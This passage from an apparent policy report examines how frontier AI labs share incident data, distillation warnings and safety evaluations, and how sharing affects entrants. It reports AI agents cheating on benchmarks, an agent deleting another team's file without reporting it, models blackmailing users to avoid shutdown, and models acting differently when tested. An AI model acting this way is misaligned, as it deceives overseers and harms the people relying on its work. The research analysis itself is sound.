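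For this to work, members would have to report how much customers use their models as well as how often the models fail, and labs may regard usage figures as commercially sensitive. The rates would also be less reliable than in insurance, because one lab's agent may delete records far more often than another's, whereas a house's risk of fire doesn't depend on which company insures it. A detailed account of why an agent deleted the records is more like a red-team finding, and an entrant would again need engineers to use it.

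### When two leaders pool without the entrant

So far we have assumed that the entrant can read the pool. Suppose instead that two leaders share only with each other. Each knows 80 types of failure, 60 of which the other also knows, so their pool holds 100 types. Each leader learns of 20 new types, and if it repairs 90% of the types it knows about, its total repairs rise from 72 to 90.

If customers or regulators then come to expect 90 repairs, an entrant that knows 20 types must find another 70. That costs $70 million even if it can fix every type it knows. At a repair rate of 40%, it would need to know 225 types to fix 90, and finding the other 205 would cost $205 million. It would do better to spend some of that money on engineers to raise its repair rate.

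Without a pool, each leader would have made 72 repairs, and an entrant that could fix everything would have had to spend $52 million to match them. The closed pool adds $18 million, bringing the total to $70 million, or $70 per user for a lab with a million users.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is closer to this closed pool than to the open one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the agreement's six members include no start-ups or smaller companies, and that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member either. The members include firms some way behind the frontier, so sharing may narrow the gaps among the six while widening the gap between them and everyone else.

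Customers can't count a lab's repairs, so their expectations would probably rise through a certificate, a shared test or a formal standard. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If firms that share findings privately also write the standard, they could set it at a level they have already reached together, though antitrust law limits how far rivals can shut others out. If the standard stays at 72, the leaders still have safer products, but the entrant's costs do not rise.

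### How large are these sums beside the cost of compute?

A new frontier lab also has to pay for compute, the processing power that trains and runs its models. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that such costs have multiplied by between two and about 3.1 each year. If that growth had continued, a comparable training run in 2026 would cost between about $1 billion and $3.8 billion.

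| Cost of training compute | Entrant's full $70 million as a share | The pool's extra $18 million as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| $130 million (2023 estimate) | 54% | 14% |
| $1.0 billion (2026, if costs doubled each year) | 7% | 1.7% |
| $3.8 billion (2026, if costs grew 3.1 times a year) | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The 2026 figures are extrapolations, and actual costs could fall outside this range. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not trial runs, so the shares of a lab's whole budget would be even smaller. The $1 million price per finding is invented, but it would have to be about $15 million for the entrant's search to cost as much as the $1 billion training run.

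Access to shared incidents and red-team findings therefore seems unlikely to decide who can build a frontier model. Korinek and Vipra expect compute to remain a bottleneck. They argue that rising investment needs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, although market growth increases it. Their example of successful entry is Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three labs' models within 17 months of the company's founding in March 2023, before the Forum's members had signed their agreement. They take this as a sign that an entrant can challenge the leaders if it is willing to spend enough.

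Pooling probably matters most for entrants that build on open-weight models. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training a new one. If a start-up spends $20 million on adaptation, a $70 million search for failures becomes its largest expense. Such a firm may not compete at the frontier, but it can compete for a bank or hospital that wants a cheaper model and will not accept an unsafe one.

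A cost comparison also leaves out time. An entrant that needs six months to find what the leaders already know may release its model after they have released a better one. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier, so a six-month delay would triple the gap.

### Sharing against distillation

Sharing data on jailbreaks and incidents can make both leaders and entrants safer. Sharing data on distillation is a harder case because it is meant to stop followers from copying leaders. It also affects the largest cost of entry, compute, because a follower that copies a stronger lab needs less compute than that lab did.

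The amounts at stake are correspondingly larger. US authorities estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Such estimates are uncertain because some users of a cheap copy would never have paid for the original. But if the loss were $2 billion a year and sharing recovered one-twentieth of it, the leaders would gain $100 million a year, more than the entrant's total spending on search in the example.

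Leaders have a strong reason to share warnings about distillation campaigns because a follower needs to get past only one of them. Suppose three leaders each independently catch half of all campaigns, and a follower tries all three. If they don't share warnings, the follower fails only when all three catch it, so it gets past at least one 87.5% of the time. If one leader's warning leads the others to block the campaign, the follower succeeds only when all three miss it, which happens 12.5% of the time. These figures assume that the follower can't return with new accounts.

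Bloomberg Law reported on 6 April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, called this a strong first step and said that the firms would also report attempts publicly. Just Security, using a list from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, says useful data could include signs of linked accounts, the networks that requests come from, patterns of use, and prompts converted into codes that another lab can match without reading the text. It is unclear which of these data the three labs exchange.

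Just Security nevertheless says that US companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop" distillation. They seem to collaborate on detecting it but not on acting against it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee on 4 June that clearer legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In spoken remarks that Just Security quotes, Meserole said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it".

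The April reports were about detection, so they are compatible with Meserole's account. Most likely, by June the labs were cautiously comparing signs of distillation, but each was deciding alone what to block. In the example, the follower's chance of getting through would then be between 12.5% and 87.5%. Just Security's contributors had helped shape a bill that would relax the antitrust limits, so they had a reason to stress how little the labs could do, though their article acknowledges some limited sharing through the Forum.

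Cooperation on safety in general appears to have grown since then. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company's safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been active for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He was probably describing newer work, since the distillation exchange was at least five months old by then. His statement does not show that the labs had begun to block distillers together.

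There is little sign so far that the sharing has held followers back. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, seven months after the first reports of sharing, its lag on Raschka's measure was about half that of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop the earlier Kimi K3. The lag might have been even smaller without the labs' warnings, or Moonshot's progress might owe little to distillation. Martindale (2026) explains in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that labs may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that it is much harder to stop a follower from buying other people's conversations with a model.

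The public case for this sharing is about security. In written testimony, Meserole accepts that distillation has many legitimate uses, but argues that large-scale copying against a provider's terms transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A foreign government could then use those capabilities in cyberattacks. If the copy's developer releases it openly, criminals can use it too, and nobody can monitor how. Just Security adds that even if the developer trains such a model to refuse dangerous requests, users can cheaply undo that training.

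SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that a capable open model can have very weak safeguards, but they don't show where its abilities came from. Meserole said in the hearing that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut this lead to four to six months. Better chips, more spending or independent research could also have narrowed it. The security argument is much stronger if distillation caused most of the narrowing.

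Fudan University presents the campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress and especially its open-source models. A Chinese university may have its own reasons to favour that explanation, just as the Forum has to emphasise security. Blocking distillers serves the leaders' profits and the security aim equally well, so we can infer little about their motives from it.

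Shared warnings about distillation could harm even entrants that don't copy other labs' models. Many start-ups build products on the leaders' models and send them large numbers of automated requests, which can look like distillation. Suppose each of three labs wrongly flags 1% of such customers, independently of the others. If each lab acts alone, about one customer in a million loses access to all three. If every lab blocks any customer that another lab flags, about 3% do. Labs can reduce this risk by investigating customers flagged by another lab instead of blocking them automatically.

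The bill that Just Security's contributors helped shape would protect both small and large developers that share distillation warnings in good faith. Its distillation category covers only China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, so ordinary copying by an American or European start-up would fall outside it. The bill would also let labs agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models after giving written notice, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). A joint delay would give distillers less to copy, but it would also make start-ups that build on those models wait for them.

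## Do shared evaluation suites help entrants or favour the labs that write them?

Publishing an evaluation suite gives other labs some of the benefit of the leaders' research spending, whereas sharing warnings about distillation protects that spending. To build a suite, experts choose which dangers to test for, write tasks that bring them out, decide what counts as a safe answer, and build a scorer that can recognise one. Any number of labs can then run the suite.

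Suppose a suite that tests whether AI agents leak customer data costs $3 million to build and $30,000 to run on one model. Ten labs that each build their own spend $30.3 million between them. If one lab builds the suite and the other nine copy it, the total is $3.3 million. Each of the nine saves $3 million, which is 15% of a start-up's $20 million budget but only 0.015% of a larger lab's $20 billion budget.

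A suite is also easier for a small lab to use than a red-team finding. An engineer can run a test without knowing why its writers chose each task. The score shows where the model is weak, though fixing the weakness still takes absorptive capacity.

Published prize money gives a rough idea of what test material costs. In spring 2025 the testing company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in which participants attacked 22 models. According to Gray Swan (2025), they made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and won $171,800. That comes to about $2.80 per successful attack, or $7,800 per model, not counting staff and computing costs. Many attacks that succeed on one model also work on others, so testers can reuse them on models that were not in the contest.

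### What the free tools leave a lab to pay for

The AI Security Institute offers Inspect, a free framework that handles the routine parts of testing. It sends tasks to a model, gives agents tools and an isolated computer to work in, and scores and records what they do. Users can also draw on over 100 ready-made tests. Anthropic offers Petri, an open-source framework in which AI agents create test environments for other models. One model simulates the user and the surrounding software, and another scores the conversation. Petri runs on top of Inspect, which reduced the work needed to build it.

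AILuminate is a shared safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It launched in December 2024 with 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm. Developers could practise on half of them, and MLCommons kept the rest hidden for official grading.

An entrant that uses these tools pays for computing and for staff who can interpret the results. OpenAI (2025) said the evaluations in its exchange of tests with Anthropic were "overall straightforward to run", but that more standard tooling would make them easier. Both labs had experienced safety teams, so a start-up might find the same work harder.

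### Who decides what counts as safe?

That exchange also shows how the writer of a test can influence who passes it. In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarised Anthropic's half of the exercise.

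| | OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false answers, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery of users, sabotage, self-preservation |
| Better results | Claude was best at putting developers' instructions above users' | o3 behaved most robustly |
| Worse results | Some jailbreaks worked better than on o3, and Claude often refused factual questions | The other three more often helped with harmful requests, such as making drugs |

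One of OpenAI's tests used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. An automated grader marked the two Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the difference. The grader often missed refusals that redirected the user instead of declining bluntly, and it erred more often on Claude's answers. A grader can therefore unintentionally favour one lab's style of answer. Anthropic had a rival's researchers checking the answers, but an entrant that scored badly on a shared suite might have to find such errors itself.

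A test can also be biased against the lab that writes it. Another part of the exercise replayed conversations that OpenAI's red-teamers had developed to defeat particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had designed those attacks for Claude. This disadvantage may be temporary, because a lab can train its next model against the failures it found, while an entrant first sees them when the suite comes out.

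Test writers also have to decide how bad each kind of failure is. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and gave more false answers. In an invented test of 100 questions, suppose model X refuses 70, gets 15 right and gets 15 wrong, while model Y refuses 10, gets 50 right and gets 40 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, Y beats X 10 to 0. If a wrong answer loses two points, X beats Y −15 to −30. X leads whenever the penalty exceeds 1.4 points, and reasonable experts could choose a penalty on either side of that.

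Labs don't necessarily write suites to make themselves look good. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall earlier experiments in which models, including Anthropic's own, would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. But a lab can report its failures honestly and still test mainly for the dangers its own researchers think about most.

Each lab learned something about its rival from the exchange. OpenAI learned that Claude was most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past, while o3 resisted these better and failed mainly on encoded text. OpenAI also saw some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing, and found that most of Anthropic's other concerns matched its own research priorities. Both labs published their findings, so an entrant could read about the same weaknesses, but it could get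 its own model tested this way only if a leading lab agreed to do it.

Even the leading labs could not rely on access to each other. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's special access after a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, and that both labs said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

### More attempts and more practice

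Labs that had no part in writing a test can still gain an advantage by taking it more often. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, which are used to rank the models. The arena doesn't measure safety, but labs could gain the same advantage on a safety leaderboard with similar rules.

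*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main arena before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 on the main arena, the start-up Reka tested one, and academic labs tested none.

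Publishing only the best of several versions' scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. A typical margin of error in the paper is about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of two identical versions will score about 6 points above their true level on average, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

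Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper is less clear about how much a lab gains from testing many versions. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. If the 38-point gap between the two real versions is typical, 20 versions would gain roughly 60 points, which is closer to the lower estimate. One pair is weak evidence, though, and part of the gain would be real, because a lab that tests many versions can also find one that users prefer.

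Large developers also collected more data. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the arena's test prompts and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The arena showed some models from Google and OpenAI in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, but never showed Reka's in more than 3.3%. Developers that served their own models could see every prompt those models received, while those whose models ran on someone else's computers could often request only 20% of the data.

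Singh and colleagues measured the value of arena data by training versions of a model on different data mixtures. Increasing the share of arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks, so the arena data mostly improved its performance on this kind of test.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena and whose chief executive has accused the leading labs of forming a cartel. The arena's operators disputed the analysis and said any developer could submit more models. The paper partly supports them, since Cohere submitted four private versions once it knew this was allowed. But the policy gives the most help to labs with many versions to submit, and none to small developers that don't know about it.

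In December 2024, after Cohere complained, the operators published a policy in which they promised to show models at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues still saw large differences in those rates the following spring. They proposed requiring developers to publish every score and limiting them to three private versions at a time. With three identical versions instead of 27, the average gain from luck would fall from about 20 points to about 8. Since then the arena has become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, so large labs are now potential customers as well as contestants.

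### When passing becomes a condition of sale

An entrant may lose some customers because of a low rank, but a required test can shut it out completely. Suppose banks will buy an AI assistant only if it has passed a suite that costs $2 million per model. A leader with 10 million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while an entrant with 100,000 pays $20. If each customer brings in $10 of profit a year before testing costs, the entrant needs 200,000 customers to cover one test a year, or 800,000 if it releases four versions a year and has to test each one.

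The same requirement could also save the entrant money. Without a common test, 20 banks might each demand their own $300,000 audit, or $6 million in total. A lab with no track record may also need an independent result more than a well-known lab does. The effect of a required suite on entrants therefore depends on whether buyers accept it in place of their own checks or require both, and on how much of the cost is fixed. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could influence both factors.

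Companies already sell this kind of proof. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers entering regulated fields an outside evaluation with documents meant to satisfy regulators and auditors. The page shows that Gray Swan expects demand, but it doesn't show how often buyers insist on such documents.

### Why published tests wear out

The longer a test has been public, the less buyers can rely on a high score as a sign of a safe or capable model, because models may have learned the answers in training. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions in a 100-question test, but has learned the answers to 40 of them in training. It gets those 40 right and half of the other 60, for a score of 70. A rival that can solve 60 without having learned any answers in training scores only 60. The test ranks the weaker model first, which is a particular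 problem for an entrant that has avoided training on the questions.

Training on a test can also make a model better. Anthropic has studied whether AI agents acting as automated researchers can train faults such as deception and flattery out of other models. The study suggests measuring success with public benchmarks, including MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks. If such agents worked well, an entrant with few safety researchers could gain a lot from them. But the more that labs use a benchmark to guide training, the less its scores show about how models behave elsewhere.

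Agents can also look up the answers during the test. NIST calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information that its testers did not mean it to have and that it would not have in the real task.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how often models cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each of 22 models tried 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only about 26% of the tasks without it. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others found the answers in files belonging to the test system. The share of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions forbade it and threatened automatic failure, yet eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Kouremetis works for Dreadnode, a security company that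 sells tools in this field, but the method was thorough, and all 1,518 attempts were audited individually.

An earlier NIST review found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a well-known cybersecurity benchmark. That is a share of all attempts, including failed ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the 37.1% figure. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. A leading lab has the resources to check thousands of records like this. An entrant that relies on the published score may unknowingly compare itself with inflated results.

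A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, since a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen. Testers have to make the tasks more realistic, which raises the cost of writing them.

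### Secret tests and the people who hold them

Testers keep a held-out test secret from developers so that nobody can train a model on it. Its scores stay informative for longer, but an entrant can't practise on it and may learn that its model failed without learning why. Whoever holds the test decides which models to include, how many attempts to allow and how much to tell each developer.

| | Open test | Held-out test |
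|---|---|---|
| Use to an entrant | It can practise, find its own weaknesses and repeat the test cheaply | It can earn a score that customers trust |
| Main weakness | Models learn the answers or look them up | Developers can't easily check the questions or the scoring |
| Who has the advantage | Labs that practise most | The holder, and labs it treats well |

AILuminate's split into practice and hidden prompts gives entrants some of both benefits and provides a check on memorisation. If a model gives safe answers to 95% of the practice prompts but only 80% of the hidden ones, and the two sets are equally hard, its developer has probably trained it too closely on the practice set.

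A test is also hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's own computers. OpenAI tested Claude through a public API, which lets software send questions to a model, so every question passed through Anthropic's systems. A contract can forbid the developer to read or train on the questions, but the tester may be unable to check that it complied. With an open-weight model, the tester can run the test on its own machines without showing the developer the questions. Labs with closed models and frequent releases, mostly the leading ones, are therefore best placed to learn a secret test.

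Testers can respond by replacing the questions, if they can pay for new ones. Gray Swan has held 19 public contests since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes, partly to collect new attacks. It uses these attacks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison launched on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes the tests, keeps the questions private and publishes the scores for anyone to use.

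One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and the testers repeated each version of a scenario five times.

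| Models | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on this benchmark. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, emphasises the poor results of open-weight models, but the two worst models were closed ones from large companies. The best open-weight model also cheated less than the worst Gemini 4 model. Small differences mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

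The ranking depends on which kind of safety is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads. A bank that worries most about hostile emails might therefore choose a different supplier from one that worries about agents cutting corners. Gray Swan publishes many separate scores, which lets an entrant compete on one kind of safety before it can match the leaders on all of them.

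An entrant still has to get its models tested. Gray Swan had reward-hacking results for only 20 models at launch, compared with 54 for its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A good score from an outside evaluator could help an unknown lab win a cautious customer, but customers may suspect that a lab without a score has something to hide.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to the kind of companies it ranks, and it is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. Nvidia's involvement has not obviously helped its results so far, since its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest.

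General rules on independence leave room for subtler pressure. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the minimum conditions for outside evaluators written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. The conditions require evaluators to disclose when a competitor of the tested lab owns part of them, but don't expressly bar that competitor from controlling them. The conditions also can't stop an evaluator from softening its findings in the hope of being allowed to test the lab's next model. Leading labs have the most influence of this kind because evaluators most want to see their unreleased models.

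## Why do labs contribute less than they take, or hide their worst findings?

Labs choose what to report about their own models, and many findings never reach a pool. Some would help rivals but take work to prepare, so each lab prefers to leave that work to others. Others would embarrass the lab that reported them or could be used against it in court.

### Paying for what others read

Free-riding means using what others contribute while contributing little oneself. Suppose six labs each have one finding, such as a new family of jailbreaks. Writing it up, removing customer data and checking it with lawyers costs $1 million, and the resulting report is worth $400,000 to each of the other five labs. If labs can read the pool without contributing, a lab that shares pays $1 million and gets nothing in return. So no lab shares, although each report would have been worth a total of $2 million to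 the others.

Under a reciprocity rule, a lab that shares pays 1 for access to five findings worth 2 in total, so it gains 1. But sharing also helps its five rivals. If it loses 0.1 in sales to each of them, its gain falls to 0.5. Once it loses more than 0.2 to each, it does better to stay out of the pool.

The rule also doesn't get a pool started, because the first lab to contribute loses 1 and has no other lab's data to read. A lab gains by joining only when at least three others have contributed, or four if each rival reduces its gain by 0.1. PayNet's first lenders also took the risk that too few others would join.

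Leaders have less reason to stay in the pool than entrants do. The pool is worth 2 to an entrant that knows none of the findings, but only 1 to a leader that already knows half of what its rivals report. That just covers the leader's cost of contributing, so any lost sales would make it leave. The pool is therefore most likely to lose the labs that entrants could learn most from.

A lab can also satisfy the rule with a worthless contribution. If it spends 0.1 describing a jailbreak that everyone already blocks, it gains 1.9 instead of 1. If all six labs do this, each loses 0.1 and learns nothing.

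### Sharing as a reason to do less research

Sharing can break down even if reports cost nothing to prepare and the firms don't compete. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) show this in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, two firms each choose how much to spend on protecting their computers. Firm *i* tries to minimise its total expected cost,

*P*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *θ*ⱼ*x*ⱼ)*L*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ.

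Here *L*ᵢ is the firm's loss from a breach, *P*ᵢ is the probability of a breach, and *x*ᵢ is the firm's own spending. The other firm spends *x*ⱼ and shares a fraction *θ*ⱼ of what it learns.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 on security without sharing. If both share half of what they learn, each spends $6.67, two-thirds as much, and is just as secure because it gets the equivalent of another $3.33 from its partner.

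Now firm 1 stops sharing but keeps reading. Firm 2 has to go back to spending 10. Firm 1 still receives half of that, so it can cut its own spending to 5.

| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both share half | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Only firm 2 shares | 5 | 10 |
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |

Gordon and colleagues prove that if two firms choose how much to share and have no other incentive to do so, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. When a firm shares more, its partner can do less research, so the firm has less to learn from the partner. If one firm stops sharing, the other gets nothing for its openness and has no reason to continue.

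Forcing both firms to share saves them both money. Each still spends less on research than would be best for the pair, because it ignores the benefit to its partner. Forced sharing can also make a firm less secure. In one example, a breach would cost the firm 100. When it starts to receive a partner's information, it cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains because it saves more than the added risk costs it. An AI lab might make the same choice when much of the added risk falls on other people.

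Gal-Or and Ghose's model gives more reason for optimism, because one firm's sharing encourages the other's. Which model fits AI labs better depends largely on whether a lab would use a rival's findings to replace its own red-teaming. A list of working jailbreaks could save a lab weeks of testing, which supports the more pessimistic model. But a lab that cut its red team too far would lose its absorptive capacity, the skill it needs to use the list, and this limits free-riding somewhat.

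Gordon and colleagues deliberately left rivalry out of their model. They note that profiting from a competitor's breach would by itself give a firm a reason not to share. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified one of the industry centres set up to share such information.

### A government exchange that lost most of its users

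The US government has since run a much larger pool. In 2016, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service through which companies and public bodies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks and ways to block them. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tracked its use in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

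| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The exchange depended on very few contributors. The total collapsed in 2022 after one federal partner, which had shared about 9 million items, stopped participating. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity platform joined in March. That platform supplied 89% of the collection that all participants can read.

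Free-riding could also explain why the exchange relied on a few members, but not why so many users left. Half had gone by 2021, when the exchange still carried almost 10 million items, and someone who only wants to read without contributing has no reason to leave while there is so much to read. DHS OIG instead blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. An earlier inspection had reached a similar conclusion, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

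Perhaps users found the data unhelpful. The inspectors had little chance of discovering this because only 10 of the 135 participants they approached gave feedback. Those 10 called the service useful, but people who find a service useful are probably more willing to respond.

The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) was more positive, finding that threat sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024. The two accounts are compatible, because the total rose tenfold in 2024, even if one company caused most of the increase. The joint report also singled out the Department of Commerce for sharing threat information only when it had to.

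### When silence fails to give a lab away

Strategic withholding means holding back or distorting findings because rivals, regulators or courts would use them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981 why this should, in theory, be hard to get away with.

As with firms that reveal their costs, disclosure should spread from the safest lab downwards until only the least safe is silent. If safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, customers first assume that a silent lab scores 50, so the labs above 50 publish. Customers then infer that the labs still silent average 25, so the labs between 25 and 50 publish too, and so on.

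The argument works only if customers know that a silent lab has a score. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose 50 of 100 labs have run a safety test and half of these found a flaw. The untested models are flawed at the same rate, but nobody knows which ones. The 25 labs with clean results publish them, and the other 75 say nothing. Of those 75, 25 know their model is flawed and another 25 have a flaw they haven't found. Customers should therefore put the chance that a silent lab's model is flawed at 50 in 75, or two-thirds. A lab that admitted its flaw would raise that to certainty, so it does better to stay silent, because customers can't tell it apart from the labs that never ran the test.

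How well this works depends on how many labs run the test.

| Labs that ran the test | Clean results published | Silent labs | Chance that a silent lab's model is flawed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5 | 95 | 53% |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 67% |
| 90 | 45 | 55 | 91% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Labs that hide flaws also harm honest labs that have not run the test. If half of all models are sound, and a customer would pay 100 for a sound model and nothing for a flawed one, an untested model is worth 50 on average. If half the labs have run the test and only those that passed publish their results, an untested model sells for only 33, because the customer suspects that the lab is hiding a failure. Entrants are more likely than leaders to have untested models, since they have less money for testing.

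Requiring labs to publish every result would end the hiding, but it could also discourage testing. When labs can hide bad results, a lab that tests its model has an even chance of selling it at 100 or at 33, which averages 67. A lab that doesn't test gets 33, so the test is worth up to 33 in extra sales. If labs must publish every result, a lab that tests has an even chance of 100 or 0. That averages 50, the same as an untested model would fetch under that rule, so the test brings no extra sales on average. The lab might still run it to find and repair flaws, or because the law required it.

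Incidents are even easier to hide than test results. Customers can ask whether a lab has run a well-known test, but they can't tell whether one of its agents tried to leave a test environment, and a near miss often has no victim who could report it.

The findings that labs withhold are also likely to be the most valuable. In the earlier example, an entrant could learn of 70 new types of failure from a leader. Suppose 60 of these would each do $1 million of damage if unrepaired, and the other 10 would each do $20 million. If the leader shares only the 60, the entrant receives 86% of the findings but 23% of their value. An incumbent bank can use partial disclosure to discourage a rival, but a lab could deprive an entrant of the most valuable findings merely by trying to avoid a lawsuit.

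### Reports that mislead

A lab can also misstate a finding it contributes. Most models of information sharing assume that firms tell the truth once they have joined a pool. Gordon and colleagues describe an exception, a 1993 model by Ziv in which members of a trade association compete on quantity and tell each other their costs. Firms would profit from sharing if everyone were honest. But each firm gains by understating its costs, because rivals that expect it to produce a lot will produce less.

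The earlier example of quantity competition shows how strong the temptation is. If lab A has a cost of 6 per unit and lab B knows it, B produces 10 units and A earns 16. If A persuades B that A's cost is zero, B produces only 8 units and A earns 25.

Ziv's solution is to charge firms more the lower the cost they report. In the example, any charge between 9 and 15 for reporting a cost of zero would work. A high-cost lab would refuse to pay it, since lying gains it only 9. A lab whose cost is zero would pay, since it would lose 15 if B thought its cost was high. The firms can pay these charges to one another, which makes the scheme less expensive for them as a group.

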